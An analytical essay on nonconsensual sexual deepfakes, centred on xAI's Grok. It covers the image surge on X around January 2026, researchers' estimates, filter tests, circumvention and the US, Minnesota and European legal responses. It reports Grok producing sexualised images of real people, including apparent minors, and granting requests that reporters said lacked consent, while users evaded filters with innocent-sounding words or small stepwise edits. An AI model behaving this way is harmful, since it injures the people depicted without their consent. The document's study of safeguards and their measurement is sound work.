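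A lack of skill still limits some people. In a study described by the University of Florida, researchers examined more than 280,000 posts on 4chan and 78,000 on Reddit from the second half of 2025. They identified users they call "educators", who answered beginners' questions and pointed them to resources. About 56% of these educators helped less experienced users become more advanced. If beginners need this much help, some others probably give up. But the study could observe only people who had sought out a forum. These people were unusually determined, and many carried on despite knowing that what they were doing was illegal.

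Users who want sexual content appear to strongly favor models with weaker safeguards. They largely ignored Stable Diffusion 2, which had filtered training data, and kept using the first version. In a comparison of ten open video model families, Kamachee and colleagues found that Wan accounted for 40% of search results in sexual communities on Reddit but only 16% in ordinary ones. One capable model without good safeguards can therefore undo much of the benefit of other developers' caution. A few developers can also greatly influence how easy abuse becomes, at least until someone releases a better model.

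Evidence from hosting and payments is mixed. Civitai's ban shows that payment companies can make a large site change its rules. The 5,000 models that reappeared on Hugging Face are about a seventh of the Oxford count. Much of the collection may therefore have become harder to find, although other copies could exist on sites nobody has searched.

Undressing websites also depend on large companies. Mantzarlis found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery to 62 of the 85 sites, and that 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. Some took card payments through intermediaries, which made it harder for payment companies to see what the payments were for. A later review, Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, found the services no less entrenched, despite some progress in limiting the spread of the images.

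A refusal probably helps most when the user has no other tool yet. A 13-year-old who impulsively decides to make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph may try whatever is on his phone and, if that refuses, search the app store next. The refusal protects the classmate only if the store does not offer an app that complies, so safeguards in large services and app stores are more effective together than either is alone.

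Researchers could estimate *d* when a large host changes its rules. They could count how many of the removed models reappear elsewhere and how often people download them there, then check whether people post fewer new images on the forums. The Florida researchers suggest stricter policies at the large model repositories partly because the effect would be easy to measure.

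## The Grok case: safeguards added after release

Grok, a large image service, changed its rules in January 2026, when researchers and journalists were already counting the pictures it produced. Elon Musk's company xAI developed Grok as a chatbot and built it into his social network X. xAI and X both became part of SpaceX in February 2026.

The @Grok account replies publicly to posts on X. People can also use Grok through a private chat window on X or through its own app and website. Pictures made in these are visible to others only if the user shares them, so most of the evidence concerns the public account.

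### How the surge began

According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the public account gained image generation in March 2025 and image editing about a month later. In July xAI introduced a new image model that kept a person's face closer to the original photograph. A "spicy mode" for adult content followed on the website in August, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). On 23 and 24 December X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the network, including other people's. The button took users to Grok's website, where they could alter the picture and post the result on X.

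Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images*, dates the surge in requests to undress women and girls to 28–31 December. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it began investigating on 28 December. The same day, the @Grok account posted an apology for a picture of two girls, apparently aged 12 to 16, in sexualised clothing.

On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, The New York Times, 2026) found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many.

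Users had been able to ask the account to edit photographs since the spring, so that ability alone does not explain the surge. The new button, free access and Musk's publicity probably all contributed. Many who joined in may never have looked for an undressing app, which is a reason to doubt that everyone a large service refuses would find another tool.

### Three estimates of the sexual share

Three groups estimated how many of the pictures were sexual. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, collected images for AI Forensics, the nonprofit that later tested the tools on Hugging Face. Conger and colleagues made an estimate for The New York Times. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, made the third. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives CCDH's sample counts.

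| | AI Forensics | The New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of the pictures | 25 December–1 January | 1–7 January | 29 December–8 January |
| Pictures examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| What counted | A person in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | A sexualised image of a woman | A person of any age or sex in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual |
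| Share | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | None | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | 3.0 million of 4.6 million |

Much of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Bouchaud reports that 81% of the pictures with minimal attire showed people who appeared to be women. Counting only those gives

0.53 × 0.81 ≈ 43%

which is close to the newspaper's 41%. The CCDH included men and children, and it also counted sexual poses and fluids on people who might be fully dressed, so its figure should be higher. The dates differ too, and the AI Forensics sample mostly predates Musk's post.

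Sampling error explains very little of the gap. The CCDH's 65% comes from a random sample of 20,000 pictures, so its margin of error is less than one percentage point. The group's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is much less precise, because it is based on 101 pictures in the sample. With sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age add further uncertainty.

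All three groups relied on AI models to classify the pictures. Bouchaud checked 100 by hand, and the newspaper's reporters reviewed a selection.

None of the estimates measures consent. Some users may have asked for pictures of themselves, and some of the people depicted may not exist. Bouchaud found that 95% of the posts addressed to Grok were replies, nearly all of them to somebody else's post. This suggests that most of the people depicted had not asked for the pictures, but the figure also includes posts that only asked Grok a question. The three million pictures can reasonably be called sexualised, but nobody has shown that all of them were deepfake pornography.

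### The January restrictions

By 9 January, X had limited image generation through the public account to paying subscribers. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the separate app still let people make images without a subscription. AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22% of the public account's images before the change and nearly all of them afterwards. Subscribers could still request the same content.

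On 14 January X announced that it had taken technical measures to stop the @Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. DW reported that this applied to paying users as well. PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* reported that X also promised to block the generation of such pictures, but only in places where they are illegal.

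The public account's behavior did change. In AI Forensics' sample from 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10% of the pictures showed people in minimal attire. Conger and colleagues found that the account now largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, although it still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

The app and website continued to produce far more explicit material, including full nudity and sexual acts. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Outsiders can normally see such conversations only if someone shares them, so the sample was probably not typical of private use.

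The new limits may also have protected women better than men. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes a test by a reporter at The Verge, who uploaded photographs of himself. Grok removed his clothes from the photographs in the app, in the chat window on X and on the website, which did not require an account.

A larger test appeared in Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) on 3 February. Nine reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked the chatbot to put the people in sexual or humiliating poses. They told Grok that the people had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carried the report, gives the results:

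| | 14–16 January | 27–28 January |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 55 | 43 |
| Sexualised pictures produced | 45 (82%) | 29 (67%) |

In 17 of the 45 successful requests from the first round, the reporters had said they would use the pictures to degrade the person. Grok called a request inappropriate in only seven cases across both rounds. Its other failures to comply included error messages and pictures of different people, so some may not have been refusals. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined every request when the reporters tried the same or nearly the same wording.

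The reporters made clear to Grok whether the people depicted had consented. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the results do not show how often Grok would have produced those.

### The public account in February and March

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied Grok's public account from 19 February to 27 March, after the January limits. They collected about two million conversations and analysed 50,041 in which Grok made a picture. They counted a case only if the user explicitly asked for an intimate or sexualised picture of a real person and Grok produced one.

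An open AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human annotator confirmed 1,526 of them, or 3.05% of all the conversations screened. In 57 of the confirmed conversations, the users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Excluding those lowers the share to 2.94%.

The true share may be higher. To check the model, the team labelled 100 conversations that it had flagged and 100 that it had not. The published accuracy figures fit a single missed case among the 100 unflagged conversations. That sounds negligible, but there were 47,398 unflagged conversations in total, and missing one in 100 of them would mean about 470 further cases. The share would then be

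(1,526 + 474) / 50,041 ≈ 4.0%

A sample of 100 is also too small to rule out a share of about 8%.

The 3% is not directly comparable with AI Forensics' 53% from December, because the December figure includes anyone in a bikini, while Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request and a human check. The 3% is also not an attack success rate, because it leaves out every request that produced no picture.

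A small group of users made many of the pictures. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth of them. If X had suspended every user after the first case in the sample, and none had returned, it would have prevented

1,526 − 839 = 687

cases, or 45%. Returning would also have cost money, because only subscribers could make pictures with the public account by then.

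X could probably have detected these cases too, since the team did so with an openly available model that examined the conversation and pictures together. A similar check before publication would have stopped all 1,526 confirmed cases. It would also have blocked 1,117 pictures that the annotator did not confirm, about 2.3% of the remaining conversations. Some of those were borderline, since even trained annotators disagreed about what was intimate and whether the person was real.

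### Later findings and the company's replies

NBC reported on sexual deepfakes from Grok in April. X replied that it prohibits users from generating explicit deepfakes without consent and from using its tools "to undress real people", according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

The same article describes WIRED's review of hundreds of public links to Grok's website, which found dozens of highly sexualised pictures and videos of real women, including a politician. Some had appeared on X only days earlier. The website hid the dates of its pictures, so others may have been made before the new filters. X and xAI did not answer WIRED's questions, but the material disappeared soon afterwards.

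Researchers told WIRED that the use of Grok to undress real people appeared to have declined since January. Complaints about stricter moderation from users of deepfake forums support this, because those users had no reason to exaggerate how well the filters worked.

In June the Canadian commissioner acknowledged that the companies had added several layers of safeguards but found that they had not shown that the safeguards worked. The companies disagreed and said they were taking all reasonable steps.

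The company defended itself again on 23 November, when two US states sued it. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the users responsible had been "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". The company also said it had acted promptly to tighten protections designed to refuse requests for explicit images of minors or real people. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) adds that xAI had sued one of its users in July.

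### Permitted content, uneven rules and circumvention

The company's explanation matters because a better filter would fix the problem only if users were getting past the existing one. A service can also produce harmful pictures because its rules allow them, or because the company forbids them in one part of the product and leaves another part open.

| Period | What the evidence mainly shows |
|---|---|
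| Late December to 8 January | Grok granted plain requests for revealing pictures of adults, which the rules in force allowed |
| 9–14 January | Paying users could still make such requests |
| Second half of January | The public account refused requests that the app and website accepted |
| February and March | The public account still produced sexualised pictures despite the new limits |
| April to July | The company prohibited undressing real people, but some users still obtained sexual pictures of them, partly through circumvention |

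xAI and X told the Canadian commissioner that "adversarial users" had got round safeguards in December by using innocent-sounding words. Some probably did. But AI Forensics found that users did not need to circumvent anything, and words for revealing clothing and for removing clothes were common in the requests it collected. When X announced that it would no longer allow pictures of real people in bikinis, it implied that it had allowed them until then.

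The companies say their policies already prohibited sexual images of minors, so permissive rules do not explain why Grok produced them. Some users may have disguised their requests, but Bouchaud found cases in which Grok had granted direct ones. The written prohibition had little effect in those cases because no filter reliably enforced it.

The cases from February and March are harder to classify. Every user had made an explicit request, which suggests that many did not need to disguise what they wanted. Others changed a picture in small steps that could each look harmless. The team also counted sexual poses and enlarged body parts, which X's January announcement about revealing clothing did not clearly cover, so some of the 3% may have been permitted.

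The evidence of circumvention is stronger later in the year. According to IBTimes UK's account of the WIRED review, users often avoided explicit terms to get past the filters. Mindgard's July test also suggests circumvention, since Grok refused some attempts before others succeeded.

The company and its critics also use different definitions. The November statement concerns "explicit" images, whereas most of the January estimates include people in swimwear, so a filter could block every nude image and still allow most of what the CCDH counted.

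### What the fall in January can prove

The drop from 53% to below 10% looks like a measurement of the new filters. If nothing else had changed, it would be possible to calculate how much they blocked. Let *s* be the original share of revealing pictures and *f* the fraction of them that the filters stop. Blocked pictures also disappear from the total, so the new share is

*s*(1 − *f*) / [*s*(1 − *f*) + 1 − *s*]

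With *s* = 0.53, the share falls to 10% when *f* is about 0.90, so the filters would have stopped at least nine in ten revealing pictures.

But the users had changed as well. Before the limit, verified users made 22% of the pictures. Suppose that only 10% of their pictures were revealing all along. The share among everyone else would then have been

(0.53 − 0.22 × 0.10) / 0.78 ≈ 65%

In that case, excluding unverified users would have lowered the overall share to 10% without any filter. Such a large difference between the two groups seems unlikely, but the published figures do not rule it out. AI Forensics could test this by comparing only verified users before and after the change.

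The timing also makes it hard to attribute the drop to X's technical measures. X announced them late on 14 January, but AI Forensics took its second sample on 13 and 14 January. X may have switched on some filters before the announcement. If it did not, the drop came mostly from the subscription limit, a fading craze or users who became nervous after governments began investigating.

The refusals that Conger and colleagues observed are better evidence that the filters had an effect, because a change in the mix of users cannot explain why Grok stopped granting a particular request. They do not show how large the effect was, or whether users who were refused switched to the app. Use on X could fall while private use, which outsiders cannot count, rises.

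Fontana and colleagues do not say whether abuse rose or fell after the limits took effect, because they have no comparable data from before. Reuters' two rounds of tests do not settle the question either, because both came after the first restrictions, and with so few requests the difference between 82% and 67% could easily be due to chance.

A comparison group would help. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied three forums after the US Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act and a major deepfake website closed. It compared each forum's deepfake sections with its sections for other pornography, because anything that affected the whole forum, such as a change in traffic, would affect both. Deepfake sharing and requests increased relative to the other sections, so the two events had not suppressed the activity overall.

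Testers could have sent the same requests, with photographs of consenting people, to Grok's public account, the Grok app and a rival service before and after each restriction. If refusals had risen only on the public account, the filter there would have been the likely cause. Nobody appears to have run such a test before January.

The events show that tighter limits were feasible. X announced them 17 days after xAI began investigating, and the public account then refused requests that it had recently granted. It is still unknown, perhaps even to xAI, whether fewer people made such pictures across all of Grok. When the Canadian commissioner asked for the number of harmful deepfakes made with the standalone app and website, xAI replied that it had no reliable way to count them.

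## What laws and regulators require

Laws differ on whether xAI had to prevent Grok's pictures or only remove them after a complaint. US federal law on deepfake pornography mainly punishes publication and requires removal. Minnesota has banned undressing tools, although a court has put the ban on hold. Broader laws on business practices, online safety and privacy can require precautions but rarely specify which ones are enough.

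| US rule | What it demands | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, criminal part | Nobody may knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent | 19 May 2025 | Two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor |
| Take It Down Act, removal part | Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request | 19 May 2026 | $53,088 per violation |
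| Minnesota's ban on undressing tools | Nobody may let users undress identifiable people with a tool they own or control | 1 August 2026, on hold since 2 October | $500,000 per use, plus damages to the person depicted |
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | Businesses may not act unfairly or deceptively | Long before generative AI | Usually a court order for a first violation |

### Publication and removal

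The act that the U.S. Congress passed in 2025 makes it a crime to "knowingly publish" a deepfake online, but not to create one. If the deepfake shows an adult, prosecutors have to prove that the person did not consent, that the person had not voluntarily exposed what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting, that the picture is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher intended or caused harm. If it shows a minor, they have to prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone. Threatening to publish a deepfake in order to intimidate or extort is also a crime, punishable by up to 18 months in prison if the picture shows an adult and up to 30 months if it shows a minor.

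A man who turns a colleague's photograph into a nude image and keeps it to himself therefore does not break this law. He would break the law in England and Wales, where the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Neither rule is aimed at the company whose model made the image.

The US act also does not define "publish", so it is unclear when a generator has published something. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that a court could take the word to mean making something public, which would exclude sending a picture to one person. At least one federal court has read publishing more broadly, to include Twitter's direct messages, but in a case about a different section of communications law. On the narrower reading, a chatbot that shows a picture only to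 the user who requested it has not published it. The @Grok account did post its pictures publicly, but prosecutors would still have to prove that the company acted knowingly. That usually requires actual awareness of what the material shows, although courts have sometimes considered evidence that a defendant deliberately avoided finding out.

The removal rule applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for users' content, and to those that regularly host non-consensual intimate images as part of their business. The person depicted or someone acting for them sends a signed request that identifies the image and states in good faith that it is not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove it and must make reasonable efforts to find "known identical copies".

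This gives a victim a remedy, but only after she has found the picture. It also works less well against generated pictures than against a leaked photograph. An abuser whose fake is removed can generate a slightly different one in seconds. Because the new picture is not an identical copy, the victim has to find it and make another request.

The removal rule seems to cover deepfakes, though the act's wording leaves some doubt. The criminal part distinguishes "intimate visual depictions" from "digital forgeries", and the removal part mentions only the first, so a court could conclude that Congress left forgeries out. But the act defines a forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, so the broader reading seems more natural, and the FTC, which enforces the removal rule, is acting on that reading.

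In May 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer undressing tools. Without making formal findings, it told them that they appeared to be breaking the law, in particular by giving people no way to request removal, and advised them to comply immediately. A company could address this complaint by adding a removal form and keep selling the same tool, unless the FTC also challenged the tool as an unfair business practice. By September the agency was also inviting the public to report platforms that miss the removal deadline, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

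### Objections to the federal law

Because the act restricts pictures based on what they show, a court might apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding First Amendment test. The government would have to prove that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. The criminal part has a good chance of passing. The highest courts of six states, including Minnesota, have upheld similar state laws, most of them under strict scrutiny, although one decision is not binding. Like those laws, the federal act requires knowledge or intent and makes exceptions for matters of public concern.

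Critics have focused on the removal rule, which had no counterpart in the state laws. They argue that people will use it against lawful pictures and that users whose posts are removed have no way to challenge the decision. The incentives support this concern, because a platform that wrongly leaves a picture up risks a fine of $53,088, while the act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith. A cautious company would therefore remove almost anything reported to it. Requiring a signed statement discourages some false requests, but giving the person who posted the picture a right of appeal would address the objection more directly.

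Platforms may also invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from many claims over material posted by others. The Take It Down Act does not specify how it interacts with Section 230. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FTC could argue that the newer act implicitly overrides Section 230 in removal cases, and a court would have to decide. Section 230 does not protect platforms from federal criminal charges.

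### Minnesota's ban

The Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting a user "nudify" an image or video with it, or from doing so on the user's behalf. It also bans advertising such a service. To nudify means to alter or generate a picture so that it shows an intimate part that an original picture of an identifiable person did not show. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body part belongs to the person depicted.

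The state's attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person depicted can sue for up to three times their actual losses, as well as punitive damages.

The law sets no standard for adequate safeguards; a company complies only if its tool never undresses anyone. A service that stopped 99.5% of 10,000 requests to undress real people would have an excellent result by the standards of the published filter tests, but it could still owe up to $25 million for the remaining 50 pictures. xAI calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 such pictures would owe $50 billion, as TechSpot reported. Both figures assume the maximum penalty, and a court could impose much less on a company that had tried hard to prevent the pictures. But the law does not guarantee a reduction, and xAI objects in its complaint, as described by Fortune (2026), that there is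 no "safe harbor" for companies that make good-faith efforts.

The law exempts tools that require "technical skill", which it defines as substantial, individualised skill and judgement by a human creator. This protects conventional photo-editing software, in which a person has to paint the body by hand, but probably not a web page where a visitor uploads a photograph and presses a button.

Open-weight models are harder to classify. A developer no longer controls a copy that someone has downloaded, but the Minnesota law also forbids letting people download a tool that can undress someone. The law's exemption for tools that take skill to use might not cover a model that other people have made easy to run. Sites that host models could also invoke Section 230, since the law leaves it intact. *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), a summary for the Minnesota House, describes Section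 230 as protecting search engines and social media platforms from liability for content posted by third parties. A site that lets visitors run someone else's model is not a search engine or a social media platform in the usual sense.

### The September ruling and the October order

Governor Tim Walz signed the law on 7 May 2026, after 197 legislators voted for it and one against. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, and asked the federal court to suspend it during the case.

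To win such an order, called a preliminary injunction, a company needs a good legal argument. The court also considers whether the company would suffer harm that a later victory could not repair, how that harm compares with the harm to others from suspending the law, and what serves the public interest. On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused the injunction. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes the judge's view that a company in real fear of irreparable harm would have sued sooner. The judge also found that the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State".

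Frank's ruling left the question of whether the ban is constitutional for later, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). In Techdirt, a blog on technology law, Masnick and Moody object that three months is an ordinary amount of time to prepare a constitutional challenge, and that the older case Frank relied on involved a delay of six years.

Frank also refused to suspend the law during xAI's appeal, according to Miller's *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal* (2026). MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that the appeals court temporarily halted the law on 2 October. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which relays a CBS report. There is therefore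 little indication of whether the judges think the law is unconstitutional or only that xAI should not face the penalties before a decision.

Minnesota's law seems to have had an effect before the September ruling. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reported that Grok had already changed in the state. xAI had also told the court that it could selectively switch off the relevant editing feature. xAI could therefore comply, though doing so would also block some lawful uses.

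### Free speech and the missing exceptions

xAI accepts that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping fake nudes of people who have not agreed to them. Its main objection is that the law forbids much more than that. The ban does not mention consent, so it applies even to a woman who uploads her own photograph. It does not require the company to know what a user is doing, or anyone to share the result, and it has no exception for art, medicine, politics or education.

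Minnesota's definition of "intimate part" widens the law's scope further. It comes from the state's law on sexual offences and includes the breast, buttocks, groin and inner thigh. Kathryn Tewson, a legal expert quoted by Masnick and Moody, argues that Grok would break the law if she asked it to edit an image of her to change her sundress into a bikini. xAI says the law would also cover images of shirtless men.

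The Minnesota Attorney General's Office answered these objections in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). It first argues that the law regulates what a tool can do, not what anyone may express. It compares the ban to a federal law against devices that break copy protection, which an appeals court treated as a rule about conduct. If the courts agree, they will apply a more lenient test that does not require the state to choose the least restrictive method. xAI replies that the ban restricts content because it is defined by what a picture shows. This disagreement may decide the case, because a law without exceptions is much harder to defend under strict scrutiny.

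The state distinguishes a picture of a competitive swimmer who chose to appear in trunks from one that a program has altered to put a clothed man in trunks. Only the altered picture takes away the man's choice about how to present his body. This distinction is a good reason to protect people who did not consent, and it fits what happened to many women on X in January, but it does not explain why a person should be unable to make the same change to her own picture.

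The state answers the case for a consent exception by saying that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. That works for a couple exchanging photographs, but not for a patient who wants to see how her body might look after breast reconstruction, because she can't yet photograph the result. The state would presumably direct her to a skilled illustrator, who is slower and more expensive than a generator. Such uses may be rare compared with abusive ones, but a consent exception would protect them. It would also require companies to verify consent, which voice services have found difficult.

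The state also argues that the ban spares parody, since nobody mistakes a parody for fact. But for xAI's example of a politician as a shirtless strongman, it suggests making the picture in Photoshop, which would make it easier to recognize as fake. The ban may therefore still be a problem for satirists who want realistic pictures.

The omissions are harder to defend given Minnesota's own legal history. In 2020 the state's supreme court upheld its law against sharing intimate images without consent, partly because that law required intent and a lack of consent and exempted journalism and other protected speech. Masnick and Moody argue that legislators had a model for a law that would survive in court and ignored it. The state responds that the older approach did not work. Laws about sharing apply only once the picture exists, and according to testimony to the legislature, more than half of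 victims do not know who made it.

xAI still has a heavy burden, because it is challenging the whole law and not a particular penalty. It has to show that the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. The state points out that xAI gave no figures for lawful pictures but reported 50,000 suspended accounts, more than 70,000 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation and 244 arrests in 2026. These numbers show that many people tried to misuse Grok. They do not show how often Grok produced what those people wanted, because a company can suspend an account or file a report over a request that it blocked.

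### Weak voice safeguards and the FTC Act

No comparable federal statute requires voice-cloning companies to check consent, so consumer advocates have turned to Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

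The second condition is the easiest to meet. A grandmother who hears a clone of her grandson's voice has never dealt with the company that made it, and neither has he. Substantial injury is harder to establish against a particular company, because victims seldom learn which service a caller used. The agency can instead show that injury is likely, but it would need evidence that impostors use such services often enough. The company could answer that criminals caused the loss and that most of its customers clone voices for good reasons. That answer is weaker if a consent check would preserve nearly all of the legitimate uses at little cost.

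Advertising a check that does not work may also be deceptive. This could apply to the unenforced script that testers found at Speechify in 2026, though the customers who see the script are not usually the people it is supposed to protect.

None of the cases described here tested the argument. In *Statement of Justin Brookman* (2025), Brookman told a Senate subcommittee on behalf of Consumer Reports that existing protections had proved insufficient, and he asked for "clearer tool and platform accountability rules". With such rules, the FTC would not have to prove unfairness separately for each company.

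The FTC has a more specific rule against impersonating governments and businesses. In September 2026 it asked for comments on whether to update the rule to address advertising practices that help such scams. The rule offers little help against the frauds for which voice cloning is most useful, such as imitating someone's grandson, because the scammer poses as neither a government nor a business.

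### The inquiries and lawsuits over Grok

European regulators could use laws that require large services to assess risks before they introduce a feature. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026 under the Online Safety Act, which requires a service to update its assessment of illegal content before a significant change and allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. The European Commission opened proceedings on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which has a similar requirement for the largest platforms and allows fines of up to 6%. In February, the UK's Information Commissioner began a separate investigation into the use of personal data.

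Under such laws, compliance depends mainly on what the company knew and did before launch, so neither one harmful picture nor its quick removal is enough to show whether the company complied. Because no filter is perfect, this approach suits generators better than Minnesota's rule in one respect. But a company can write a thorough assessment and then release a weak product, so regulators have to check whether the company's measures worked.

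In June, Canada's privacy commissioner faulted X and xAI because they had not shown that their safeguards were effective. That puts the burden of proof on the company, and a list of filters is not enough if nobody has measured how many harmful pictures still get through.

In the United States, California's attorney general began investigating xAI on 14 January and two days later demanded that it stop the creation of such images. Private lawsuits followed. By August, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, these included

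- a class action by five children who allege that users turned their photographs into abuse material with Grok
- two cases brought by Arkansas families over pictures of daughters under 15
- a claim by a British member of parliament over fake images that showed her being prepared for a sexual assault.

SpaceX has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims. That is an accounting estimate, not an admission of fault. On 23 November 2026 two US states also sued SpaceX, alleging that Grok had made child sexual abuse images.

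Section 230 may protect xAI less than it protects an ordinary social network, because the protection depends partly on whether the service was responsible, even in part, for creating the material. xAI's own model produces the fakes that users request from Grok, whereas users themselves make the finished fakes they upload to X.

### What testers may lawfully do

The law restricts some of the most important tests for producing the evidence regulators ask for. The US ban on generating child sexual abuse material applies even to tests, so researchers use harmless substitutes. In November 2025 the UK government proposed making it legal for authorised developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can generate such material.

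Tests using pictures of adults are legally easier. The Take It Down Act does not punish a tester who keeps the pictures private, and it exempts good-faith disclosure for a legitimate scientific purpose. Reporters who upload photographs of themselves, as Reuters reporters did with Grok, have also consented.

Under Minnesota's ban, each outside test that gets past a company's filters could count as a violation by the company, though not by the tester, even if the person pictured had consented. The ban also makes no exception for a developer's own testing. If an employee counts as a user, a company that checks its filters on photographs of consenting staff could break the law every time it finds a failure. It could avoid this by testing with invented people, since they are not identifiable individuals, but that would not show whether the filters protect real people. A narrow exception for testing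 with consent would remove the problem without making undressing tools available to the public.

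## Judging whether prevention was reasonable

Courts, regulators and outside assessors usually judge a company after a safeguard has failed. One failure does not prove carelessness, because every filter makes mistakes. Four plausible standards can lead to different verdicts on the same case.

Suppose a company hosts an image editor that checks every request and every result. Together the checks stop 99% of attempts to undress someone in a photograph. Competitors use the same checks, and none of them suspends users who keep trying. A man uploads a photograph of a colleague and gets a nude picture of her on his seventieth attempt, after about twelve minutes.

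| Standard | Did the company do enough? |
|---|---|
| No prohibited output ever | No, because the picture exists |
| Best current practice | Yes, because no competitor did more |
| Precautions worth their cost | Probably not, because suspending him early would have cost little |
| A minimum effort to circumvent | No, unless twelve minutes counts as enough |

### No prohibited output ever

A person depicted in a deepfake suffers the same harm whether the company was careful or careless, and an absolute ban on prohibited output holds the company responsible in both cases. The ban is also simple to apply because nobody has to argue about the quality of a filter. If the company has to pay for each prohibited picture, it has a reason to keep improving its safeguards even when no regulator could say what it should do next.

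But no company can be sure of complying while it offers the feature. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology notes in its guidance *AI 100-4* that no practical automated classifier will have zero error. Testing can't rule out every failure. The only safe course is to withdraw the feature, as Minnesota's ban in effect requires. That is a reasonable requirement for a tool that people use mainly for undressing others, but users would lose much more if the tool were a general photo editor.

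### Best current practice

A company can find out in advance what its competitors do, and an assessor can check whether it did the same. The *Class Action Complaint* (Martin, Chalos and colleagues, 2026), filed on behalf of three girls and young women from Tennessee, relies partly on this standard. It alleges that xAI left out "industry-standard" measures against sexual images of children, including filtered training data, outside testing before release, and checks on requests and results. It cites Thorn's Safety by Design and NIST's guidance among the sources of the standard.

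NIST is more cautious than the complaint implies. It describes "emerging best practices", gives the weaknesses of each, and concludes that none is a comprehensive solution. A company could adopt every measure it describes and still release a product with weak safeguards.

The older objection is that a whole industry can be careless. In *The TJ Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) considered two tugs whose coal barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. With working radios, the crews would have been warned in time, but only one towing company equipped its tugs with radios. Hand held the tugs liable anyway, because an industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Voice cloning was in a similar position in 2025, when four of the six services that Consumer Reports tested relied on the user's declaration.

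The tugs' captains had their own radios on board, but the radios did not work. An assessor should likewise treat a consent script that nobody enforces as a missing safeguard.

### Precautions worth their cost

Fifteen years later, Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, put the idea of reasonable care into a formula. A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was away for 21 hours without an excuse. Whether the owner was at fault, Hand wrote, depends on whether

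*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of adequate precautions, *P* the probability of an accident and *L* the injury it would cause. Most safeguards only make an accident less likely, so the fair comparison is with the reduction in risk:

*B* < (*P*₀ − *P*₁) × *L*

*P*₀ is the probability without the precaution and *P*₁ the probability with it. In the case of the image editor, a man who never gives up will almost certainly succeed. If the company suspended him at his third blocked request, and he did not return under another name, his chance would fall to

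1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%

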